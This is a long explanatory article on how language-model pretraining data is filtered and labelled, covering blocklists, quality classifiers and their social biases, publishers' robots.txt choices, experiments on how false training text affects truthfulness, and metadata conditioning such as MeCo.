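Even a blocklist of adult and spam sites needs human judgement. When the RefinedWeb developers tested theirs on 832 million pages, it matched about 6 million. They inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches and took off the list fewer than 100 that were there by mistake, including popular-culture news sites and blogging platforms. These domains accounted for a significant portion of the matched pages. A small site listed by mistake would have had too few pages to be checked.

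RefinedWeb also leaves out Wikipedia, Reddit and the research archive arXiv, but for a different reason. Its developers wanted to test ordinary web text alone and expected others to add those sources from separate copies. Developers who add Wikipedia often upsample it, training on each article several times. This reweights the data by source, based on a general belief that Wikipedia is good text rather than on a reliability score.

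A corpus can also favour a few sources without deliberate upsampling. Google's C4 corpus, built from Common Crawl using blocklists and lists of toxic words, skews heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

### Links that Reddit users approved

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. An upvote doesn't show that a page is true, since people also upvote things that are funny or infuriating. Reddit's users weren't typical of the public either. In 2016, 71% were male, 43% called themselves liberal, and 19% called themselves conservative.

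OpenAI didn't release WebText, but other researchers built a replica called OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the replica's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest sources, with about 1.5% each.

The votes also let in a lot of unreliable news. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive output from language models, compared the replica with GPT-2's actual corpus and found at least 2.3 million documents in both. At least 272,000 of these, about 12%, came from news sites rated low or mixed for factual reporting. The ratings originally came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and many sites had none, so the true number is probably higher. At least 63,000 of the shared documents had appeared in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or put behind a warning, including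 40,000 from a pro-Trump forum.

### How a quality classifier works

Blocklists and votes can't sort billions of unfamiliar pages, so developers train a quality classifier. They choose reference texts as examples of good writing and use a random sample of the crawl as examples of ordinary text. For GPT-3, the reference texts were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had approved.

A program then turns each document into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, that record which words and short phrases it contains. The classifier gives the document a score between 0 and 1:

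score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training adjusts the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b until reference texts score close to 1 and the random pages close to 0. A phrase that is common in Wikipedia and rare in the crawl gets a positive weight, and a phrase typical of online shops gets a negative one. The developer then scores every page in the crawl and either deletes those below a threshold or gives high-scoring pages a better chance of being kept.

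Like Olmo 3's classifier, this one is not trained to judge whether a statement is true. It also applies the preferences of the people who chose the reference texts to the rest of the web. Reddit voters helped choose GPT-3's reference texts, so they influenced which pages the classifier kept, even from sites that nobody had linked to from Reddit.

### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter preferred

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description. Their version distinguished reference texts from random web pages about 92% of the time. They then scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used each school's postcode to estimate how rich, educated and urban its area was, to see whose writing the filter would keep.

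Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each difference was small, but they add up. The average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values or quadrupling of school size. The researchers' regression predicts that a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, would score about 9.5 points higher than an otherwise identical school in a 70% rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural school papers still scored well.

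Subject and style affected scores more. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by five.

Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. With so many articles, a large difference would have shown up, so the filter could not have replaced a reliability rating. The labels again came from Media Bias/Fact Check and applied to whole outlets, so the test shows that "quality" differs from rated reliability, but not how the filter treats individual false articles.

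Classifiers newer than the GPT-3 filter, such as Olmo 3's, were trained on different reference texts, so they may favour other styles and writers.

### Later tests of quality filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on text that mentioned identifiable people in English pages from Common Crawl. Two were quality classifiers in the style of GPT-3's, one with Wikipedia as its reference text and the other with OpenWebText. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of the sentences and the OpenWebText version 45%. Changing the reference text can therefore triple the amount deleted, much as changing raters can change which newspapers are deleted.

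Both classifiers were more likely to keep a harmful sentence than an average one. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those flagged as harmful by the other five filters, which look for toxic language. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test factual accuracy, but their result is another reason not to assume that a quality filter removes the text a developer wants removed.

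They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filters they found into eight types, such as word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocklists. None of the eight uses reliability ratings for news sites, though the survey covered only filters against harmful content and could have missed a reliability filter with another purpose. Recent reports disclose less. Those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 describe no such filtering, so outsiders can't tell which sources the developers favoured.

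### What audits of open corpora found

Open corpora are easier to inspect. In 2023 the *Washington Post* analysed the websites in C4 and found content tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories, despite the corpus's blocklists.

For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for passages that matched text scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, or 3.1 million. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. Because they compared wording rather than web addresses, their count can include copies on other sites.

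Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked at political leaning instead. They used human judgements of articles to label 94 of the most visited American news outlets, 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. In RefinedWeb, the left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of documents and the right-leaning ones 0.22%, a ratio of about six to one. Much of that gap comes from the larger number of left-leaning outlets, which on average supplied about 1.6 times as many documents each as the right-leaning ones.

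The same study shows that heavy selection may leave little news in a training corpus. Olmo 3's developers used one broad mix of text for the first 90% of pretraining computation and a more heavily filtered mix for the rest. The 94 outlets supplied about 1.3% of documents in the first mix and 0.12% in the second. The left-leaning outlets still supplied roughly four-fifths of that smaller share.

Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering has a limited effect on a corpus's overall political direction. But they compared finished corpora with each other, not with the unfiltered crawls, so they can't tell how much of the lean the filters caused. They also didn't measure source reliability. Olmo 3's web data keeps each page's address, so researchers could measure the reliability of its sources by repeating the count that *RealToxicityPrompts* reports for GPT-2's corpus.

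### Publishers that bar AI crawlers

Publishers also influence the mix by deciding which crawlers to let in. A website can post a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages each crawler may collect, though obeying it is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares how 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, selected using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, treat AI crawlers.

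| Measure in 2025 | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| robots.txt bars Common Crawl's crawler | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Server refuses requests labelled "ClaudeBot" | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Server refuses requests labelled "Anthropic-AI" | 18.0% | 10.2% |

The first row covers only sites that have the file. More than a quarter of the misinformation sites that were online didn't have one, and a crawler may take its absence as permission. The gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 4.6% of misinformation sites.

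An invented example shows how this could change a corpus. Suppose a crawl of fully open sites would contain 9,000 articles from reputable publishers and 1,000 from misinformation sites. If Common Crawl obeys every robots.txt file, and the sites that block it publish as much as the others, about 4,650 reputable articles and 970 misinformation articles remain. The misinformation share rises from 10% to 17% without any change in filtering. Deleting the misinformation sites would reduce their share to zero but wouldn't restore the 4,350 missing reputable articles.

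Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data, so their figures do not prove that corpora have shifted this much. The last two rows of the table also make that inference harder, because some servers refuse a crawler outright, whatever their robots.txt file says, and misinformation sites refuse ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler, about as often as reputable sites do.

Some crawlers may also ignore robots.txt files. After news reports in June 2024 that the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, had done so, 26 reputable sites went from partly to completely blocking it. When crawlers ignore the files, reputable articles stay in the corpus against their publishers' wishes. Licensing can also keep these articles in the corpus, but with the publishers' consent, since a newspaper can block crawlers and sell its archive to an AI company. Developers who can't afford licences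 would then be left with crawled data that is more skewed away from reputable sources. A new robots.txt file doesn't remove pages from copies that a developer already holds, so any shift away from reputable sources should be greatest for recent events.

### The neutrality objection

Developers already decide which publishers deserve a place in a corpus when they choose a blocklist, a set of voters or a reference text. Critics of source ratings can object that developers should leave the corpus neutral, but leaving ratings out doesn't undo those choices.

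Removing pornography and spam is much less controversial than removing newspapers, which makes blocklists easier to defend than ratings. This doesn't help the case for quality classifiers much, because few people would knowingly agree to mark down rural students or anyone who writes "I". Ratings are easier to challenge than classifiers. A publisher can read NewsGuard's criteria and dispute its score, but has no practical way to learn that a classifier dropped its pages.

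Still, the unexamined preference in existing filters doesn't justify adding another, and the two could reinforce each other. The classifier might remove some of a small rural newspaper's pages because of their style, and a low reliability rating might then exclude the rest because the paper doesn't publish a corrections policy. The existing filters also give no reason to prefer NewsGuard's list to Media Bias/Fact Check's, or to use either. That choice depends on whether removing low-rated sources makes a model more truthful, and on who is entitled to choose the rater.

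## What removing sources does to a model's truthfulness

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with and without low-rated sites and compared how often each version's answers are true. Related experiments suggest that removing these sites would improve truthfulness on some subjects and change little on most, but could make a model worse at recognising false claims.

### How false text becomes false output

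The simplest route is frequency. Suppose a corpus completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90 times and "Sydney" 10 times. If the model gives these words probabilities p and 1 − p, its total prediction error on the sentences is

−90 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.9. A model with nothing else to go on therefore learns to copy the proportions in its training data. It will say "Sydney" a tenth of the time if it picks words at random according to their probabilities, and never if it always picks the likelier word.

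Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model trained on a false story would repeat it. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu further trained an open model, Qwen3.5, on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

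The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than one story would have in a web corpus. The experiment shows that a model can learn a claim this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary pretraining. A site filter might also have missed some coverage of this story, since the one false or misleading mainstream article in the New York University sample was also about bushfire arrests.

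If a model learned only from how often claims appear, it would repeat every misconception that is more common online than its correction. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models also learn which kinds of writer tend to be truthful. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share many beliefs and a formal style, so a model might group them together and treat similar writers as likely to be right about other things. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona. They hypothesize that the model infers from a question what kind of writer is likely to be answering, then answers as that writer would.

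Researchers trained Alpaca, a small chatbot from 2023, on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set that tempts people into common misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to 164 other questions in the set rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on false answers instead cut the automated score to 10%. The training and test questions covered unrelated facts, so Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training answers. Similar amounts of training on ordinary quiz and search questions brought no improvement. Some of the gain may still come from shallow patterns, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

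Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations from invented writers. Each operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, some writers were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly all of them. A model trained on this version predicted that a reliable writer would be right about an operator it had never seen that writer use. It did not do this when trained on data in which each writer was right about a different set of operators.

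If this hypothesis is right, filtering could help or hurt truthfulness. Deleting low-rated sites removes many untruthful writers, but also some of the contrast that could teach the model to tell truthful writers from untruthful ones. Joshi and colleagues didn't test deletion, and both versions of their data contained many false equations.

Other studies suggest that models learn which sources to trust. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports an experiment with two invented news outlets that contradicted each other about fictional chatbots. Other training examples agreed with one outlet more often, and the model learned to give that outlet's answers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that, in models that handle both text and images, trust in eight news brands had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings. With so few brands, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26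 to 1. The models treated the *Daily Mail* as mildly credible, though Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. If models already learn roughly what the raters know, a rating list adds less.

The effect of false training data also depends on the kind of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct ones got about 49%, so the model had no preference for the truth. When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, models preferred the false solutions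 in 90% of comparisons.

Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, also discounted random errors more easily than a consistent false rule, although they favored the truth over one false rule that was built differently. These models are still small, and the tests were mostly arithmetic. But a propaganda network that repeats the same story on many sites is more like a consistent false rule than like scattered mistakes, so a model may be least able to discount this kind of material on its own.

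Later training also affects whether a model repeats the falsehoods it has learned. In the arithmetic experiment, the models encoded both the right and the wrong answer to an equation before outputting one, which suggests that a developer may only need to change which answer the model outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models copy errors from their training data, but that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A source filter could therefore make less difference to a finished chatbot than to the model before post-training.

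A model can give false answers that it didn't learn from a false source. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares further training on accurate Wikipedia text with further training on a chatbot's own writing, after removing claims that the chatbot's internal signals marked as doubtful. It tested three chatbots. Before this training, 30% of the claims that one of them, Mistral 7B, made in biographies were correct. Training on the accurate text raised this to 55%, and training on its own filtered text raised it to 77%. Earlier research had found that training on correct but unfamiliar facts can make models less accurate. Truthfulness therefore depends partly on whether a model limits its answers to facts it has learned well, which no choice of sources can guarantee.

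### A worked count

Suppose a filter removes 80% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones on every subject, shifting the balance toward true text. These rates are invented, but the New York University sample would give similar ones, about 86% and 13%, if low-rated sites supplied a fifth of the articles.

| Subject | Before: true / false | After: true / false | False share before | False share after |
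|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 900 / 100 | 810 / 20 | 10% | 2.4% |
| Disputed | 40 / 60 | 36 / 12 | 60% | 25% |
| Data void | 5 / 95 | 4.5 / 19 | 95% | 81% |

On every subject, the filter multiplies the ratio of false to true statements by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. But a model that simply repeats the more common version changes its answer only on the disputed subject, because it was already right on the well-covered subject and is still wrong in the data void. With these removal rates, the filter makes true statements the majority if false ones start at between 50% and about 82% of the total. To do the same in the data void, it would have to remove more than 95% of the false statements.

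The example optimistically assumes that the filter works equally well on every subject. In a real data void, much of the false text may be on aggregators that have no rating. The few accurate pages may be on small sites that lose points for having no corrections policy, and if the filter removes those pages, the void gets worse.

*Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024) shows that the effect of removing a source depends on what other sites publish. It tested models' answers before and after removing British government websites from their knowledge. Answers about widely discussed subjects, such as mental health support, changed little because news sites and forums had the same information. Answers on some other subjects got much worse. Removing an unreliable source should likewise have the largest effect where few other sites cover the subject.

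### The missing experiment

To test directly how removing low-rated sources affects a model's truthfulness, a developer could train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the domains rated below the cut-off. The developer would then ask both models about claims those domains got wrong. A third model should be trained with an equal amount of randomly chosen news removed, because any deletion reduces the quantity of text and changes its mix of subjects. Companies may have run such tests privately, but none seems to be public.

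*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) comes closest to testing how removing sources affects truthfulness. It compares models pretrained with and without the websites that ask AI crawlers to stay away, and also simulates the loss of 1,158 news publishers. Removing the news publishers hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, probably because other sites republish news or contain the same facts. However, the models trained without the opted-out sites tended to do worse on false information written to mislead them.

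These deletions were nearly the opposite of what a reliability filter would do. Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, so the opted-out sites probably included many good sources. The result points to a risk in losing reputable publishers, but it doesn't measure what a model would gain by losing bad ones.

A test of source ratings would also need questions that detect false beliefs, which general exams can miss entirely. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. On MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, the copies' scores differed by 0.31 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A developer who judged a source filter by such an exam might conclude that the filter did nothing.

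Asking directly about the altered facts is better but still not enough. Tian and Rizoiu also ran a game in which a fixed computer program guessed a country's capital from a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. They tested eight models, each trained on 1,000 copies of every false statement. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, their answers led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the answers of models trained on true statements. With half as many false statements, some models still favoured the true capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the false one more often than before. The missing experiment should therefore include tasks that use a fact, such as writing a briefing, as well as questions about the fact itself.

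A study of source removal should also test more than one amount of deletion. *Layer of Truth* (2025) offers a suitable design for isolated facts. It varies the false share of the training statements from 10% to 100% and tracks whether the model prefers the true or the false version. The same design, with low-rated sites in place of invented statements, could show whether removing half of the sites has most of the effect of removing all of them.

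### What quality filtering gained and lost

Quality classifiers don't judge truth, but experiments with them give some idea of what a model loses when data is deleted. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models on versions of a corpus filtered in various ways, then gave each model the same further training in answering questions. The models had 1.5 billion parameters each, which is tiny by current standards.

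The mildest quality filter, which removed 9% of Google's C4 corpus, raised average scores the most, by 2.5%. A filter that removed 54% raised them by only 0.7%. The effect varied widely by subject. The mildest filter improved answers to biomedical and academic questions by about 6%, even though the classifier rated those kinds of text as low in quality. Answers to questions about books got worse by 2.2% with the mildest filter and by 6.7% with the strictest. Removing the text that the classifier rated highest lowered average scores by 3.1%.

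Longpre and colleagues also removed whole groups of sources from the Pile, a corpus with 22 components. Removing its Common Crawl pages lowered average scores by 4.8%, and removing books lowered them by 2.7%. Removing social media text raised them by 0.4%. Variety mattered more than an obvious match between source and subject. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% without the Common Crawl pages but rose by 2.2% without the academic papers. The researchers advise developers to include as many kinds of source as possible.

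This is only weak evidence for preferring milder uses of ratings to broad deletion. A category such as "books" is much broader than a list of unreliable news sites, and removing a few thousand websites might not change these scores at all. Also, the tests measured whether models could answer ordinary questions, so a model could do well on them and still repeat a false story about vaccines.

### The case for not filtering at all

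Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, arguing that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
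| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and recorded each version's best result. The main measure was loss, the average −log(probability) the model assigned to the actual next token. The best loss in this comparison was 3.37, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.

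Most of the filters helped the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, however long it was trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, even though the loss was measured on C4 and on two collections of educational and textbook-like writing, the kind of text that quality filters are supposed to favour. Results on three sets of easy exam questions were noisier but followed roughly the same trend.

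The larger models could learn even from scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words in random order. Given enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most amounts of this text than with none. The researchers' explanation is that a scrambled sentence about Paris being the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France".

Nobody yet has the computing power to train on the whole web for long enough that unfiltered text beats filtered text. Larger collections need more training to reach that point. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens, but ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project from such results that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat RefinedWeb's filtering at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about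 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs, though they cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030. The projection covers only one of the five filters and extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large.

The result is weaker evidence about reliability ratings than it seems. These filters discard between half and 98% of the text, so much of the advantage of unfiltered data may come from having more of it. A rating filter would discard far less, because most domains have no rating. Loss also averages over every word in a document, so a model could get many facts about contested events wrong and still score well. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents gave it as Copenhagen.

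They argue that such text is rare, based on a small check of factual accuracy. They searched Common Crawl for documents with keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects, and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, which had the most contradiction, they found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 refuting ones. In world religions, they found an average of 5.89 supporting documents and no refuting ones. Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one in every subject, though most documents did neither.

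The four subjects are the kind taught in textbooks, and subjects like astronomy attract few disinformation campaigns. The check therefore suggests that many subjects resemble the well-covered row in the worked count, where true statements already far outnumber false ones. It doesn't measure how much false text there is about election fraud or Ukrainian laboratories, and Mohri and colleagues concede that models trained on the full crawl may learn some inaccuracies. Their data also ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-written text, which Evans and colleagues expected would make filtering for accuracy harder.

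An appendix to the *Bitter Lesson* paper works out when a filter should help. It assumes that a large model's answer reflects the training documents most similar to the question. Let P be the share of those documents that give the right answer, and let a and b be the shares of right and wrong documents that the filter keeps. The filter then improves the model's score, the logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, by

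−log(P + (1 − P) × b/a)

A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller proportion of the wrong documents than of the right ones. A very strict filter can fail to do this by deleting nearly all the right documents on a subject.

In the worked count, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2 on every subject. The improvement (using natural logarithms) is 0.08 on the well-covered subject, where P is 0.9, and 1.34 in the data void, where P is 0.05. By this measure the filter helps most in the data void, yet a model there would still give the false answer about four times out of five. A developer who tracked only the score might think the filter had solved the problem.

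### The cost of never having seen a falsehood

A model that has never read the biolabs story can't repeat it from memory, but it may also fail to recognise it when a user brings it up. Research on toxic text suggests this is a real risk. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text produced less of it, but were also worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained on a corpus from which the researchers had removed the text that was least toxic.

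*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that models can detect some misinformation through inconsistencies in the text, even without prior knowledge of the subject. They performed well on claims that got the timing of events wrong, but were more vulnerable to claims that contradicted other facts. A model with no knowledge of a subject may therefore struggle to detect propaganda that is internally consistent.

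O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how completely filtering can remove knowledge, though of biological weapons rather than misinformation. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped the documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining set. On the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up. The models also largely resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens on the subject.

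Giving the filtered models the relevant text along with a question mostly undid the effect of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Similarly, a chatbot that has never read about the biolabs could find a fact-check through a web search and explain what is wrong with the story. If the search returned RT's article instead, the chatbot would have less knowledge of its own to check the article against.

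Deleting low-rated sites would remove less of a model's knowledge of a subject than O'Brien and colleagues' filter did, because their filter checked the subject of every document, whatever its source. A domain filter that removes rt.com leaves copies of its articles on unrated aggregators, as well as news reports and fact-checks that describe its claims to refute them. The model would still train on some false text, but also on some of what it needs to recognise those claims. Deletion would therefore do less harm for well-known falsehoods than for obscure ones that no fact-checker has covered.

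O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. They had a chatbot rewrite the scientific papers with errors, hoping to obscure the real knowledge. The false documents did not clearly improve on filtering, and sometimes raised the models' scores on the real material. The researchers suspect the errors were too unconnected to form a coherent false belief, which fits Krestnikov's finding that models are partly resistant to random errors but not to consistent ones.

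They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Misinformation involves both. The details of the biolabs story are precise knowledge, while a readiness to believe in secret government plots is a tendency that a model could pick up from fiction, forums and many other sources. If they are right, deleting unreliable news sites could remove particular stories but leave the tendency in place.

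*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes keeping false claims in the training data, each labeled as false and paired with a correction. Someone would have to check and correct the claims individually, because ratings of whole sites don't identify or correct specific errors. But a developer who has such ratings could keep the pages that a filter would delete and attach the ratings to the text as warnings, which would take less work than correcting each claim.

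## Labelling sources during training instead of deleting them

Putting a page's web address before its text can help a small language model learn as much from less data. It is much less clear that this makes the model more truthful, and no published experiment seems to have used source reliability ratings as the labels.

With this approach, the developer keeps RT's biolabs article in the corpus and puts "rt.com" before its first sentence. The model still trains on examples it may need to recognise false claims.

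### How MeCo works

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its domain, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by the text. The model can use the domain to predict the text, but the training algorithm ignores any errors in predicting the domain itself. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ from source c, training minimizes

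−[log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Standard training uses the same sum without c.

The last 10% of MeCo's training uses ordinary documents with no addresses, so that the model also works when nobody supplies one. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten general tests when it had to answer without them, compared with 55.7% for standard training and 56.7% for MeCo.

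These models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7% average, so MeCo used 33% less data. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting. To estimate chance variation, they ran the last tenth of standard training on three different sets of text, and the averages differed by no more than 0.2 points. That probably understates the variation, because all three runs shared the first nine-tenths of training.

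### Results on common misconceptions

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. MeCo scored 38.5, standard training scored 35.2, and a third model, trained on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest, scored 37.8. MeCo's advantage over standard training disappears in models of other sizes, so these scores are weak evidence that labelling works better than filtering.

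| Parameters | Corpus | Standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

MeCo did better on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters and worse at all the other sizes. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on half as much text, but that doesn't explain MeCo's worse results at the other two sizes.

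TruthfulQA is also a strange measure for models this small. The standard 1.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.1 after a tenth of its training to 35.2 at the end, while its average over all ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7. It was presumably learning popular misconceptions along with everything else. The model that saw addresses throughout training scored 41.0, higher than MeCo, but did much worse overall.

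Other versions of the label make the result harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues got a TruthfulQA score of 35.6 with full web addresses instead of domains, barely above standard training, and 38.1 with only the ending of the domain, such as "org". If the gain came from learning which publishers are truthful, "org" shouldn't work nearly as well as the publisher's name.

### What a model learns from an address

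Gao and colleagues also tested whether putting a web address before a test question could steer the finished model. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. It scored 54.7% with no address, so most of the gap came from the trivia site. The model had clearly learned something about the two sites, but Fact Monster's address may have helped by suggesting the right format, since a trivia site's pages look a lot like test questions.

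The researchers put a made-up address, "www.factcheckfun.com", before the TruthfulQA questions. MeCo's score rose by 1.6 points and the standard model's by 1.9, so this gain doesn't seem to depend on training with addresses.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, always using the same string for the same domain, the average score was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. The labels therefore only need to show which documents belong together. The model can learn what each group is like from the documents themselves, without recognizing "wikipedia" as the name of an encyclopedia or using ratings from an outside rater.

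Web addresses are more practical labels than ratings because every crawled page has an address but most have no rating. The benefit also remains when the labels are incomplete. When the researchers kept the names of only the most common 0.2% of domains, which supplied 42% of the documents, and marked the rest "unknown", the average was 56.4%.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for the benefit. They trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many facts the models stored. An eighth of the training text described people whose biographies appeared 100 times each. The rest was "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared twice. The junk reduced the amount the models stored about the first group by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token,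 the reduction was only a factor of two. The models learned during training to store more from text with this token, without being told what it meant.

But "useful" in this experiment only means repeated, and the junk biographies were no less accurate than the others. A network of propaganda sites that repeats one story hundreds of times would be useful in this sense, so a model that sees the sites' addresses might learn to store their claims more efficiently.

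### Learning which sources to trust

Labels can make a model more truthful only if it relies more on sources that have been right before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases, then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always fitted the answers elsewhere in the data (xyz was a queen), and the other marked unreliable definitions, which never did.

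A second round of training used new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions about the new aliases. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered slightly but consistently more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag. During training, the model had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had learned both but relied more on those tagged reliable when it answered. A developer would want the same for RT, so that the model learns what the site publishes but doesn't repeat it as fact.

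The way training adjusts the model's internal numbers may explain this result. After the first round, an adjustment that helped the model predict a definition with the reliable tag also tended to move its answers to related questions toward that definition, and this happened less with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the difference directly but don't think it fully explains the result.

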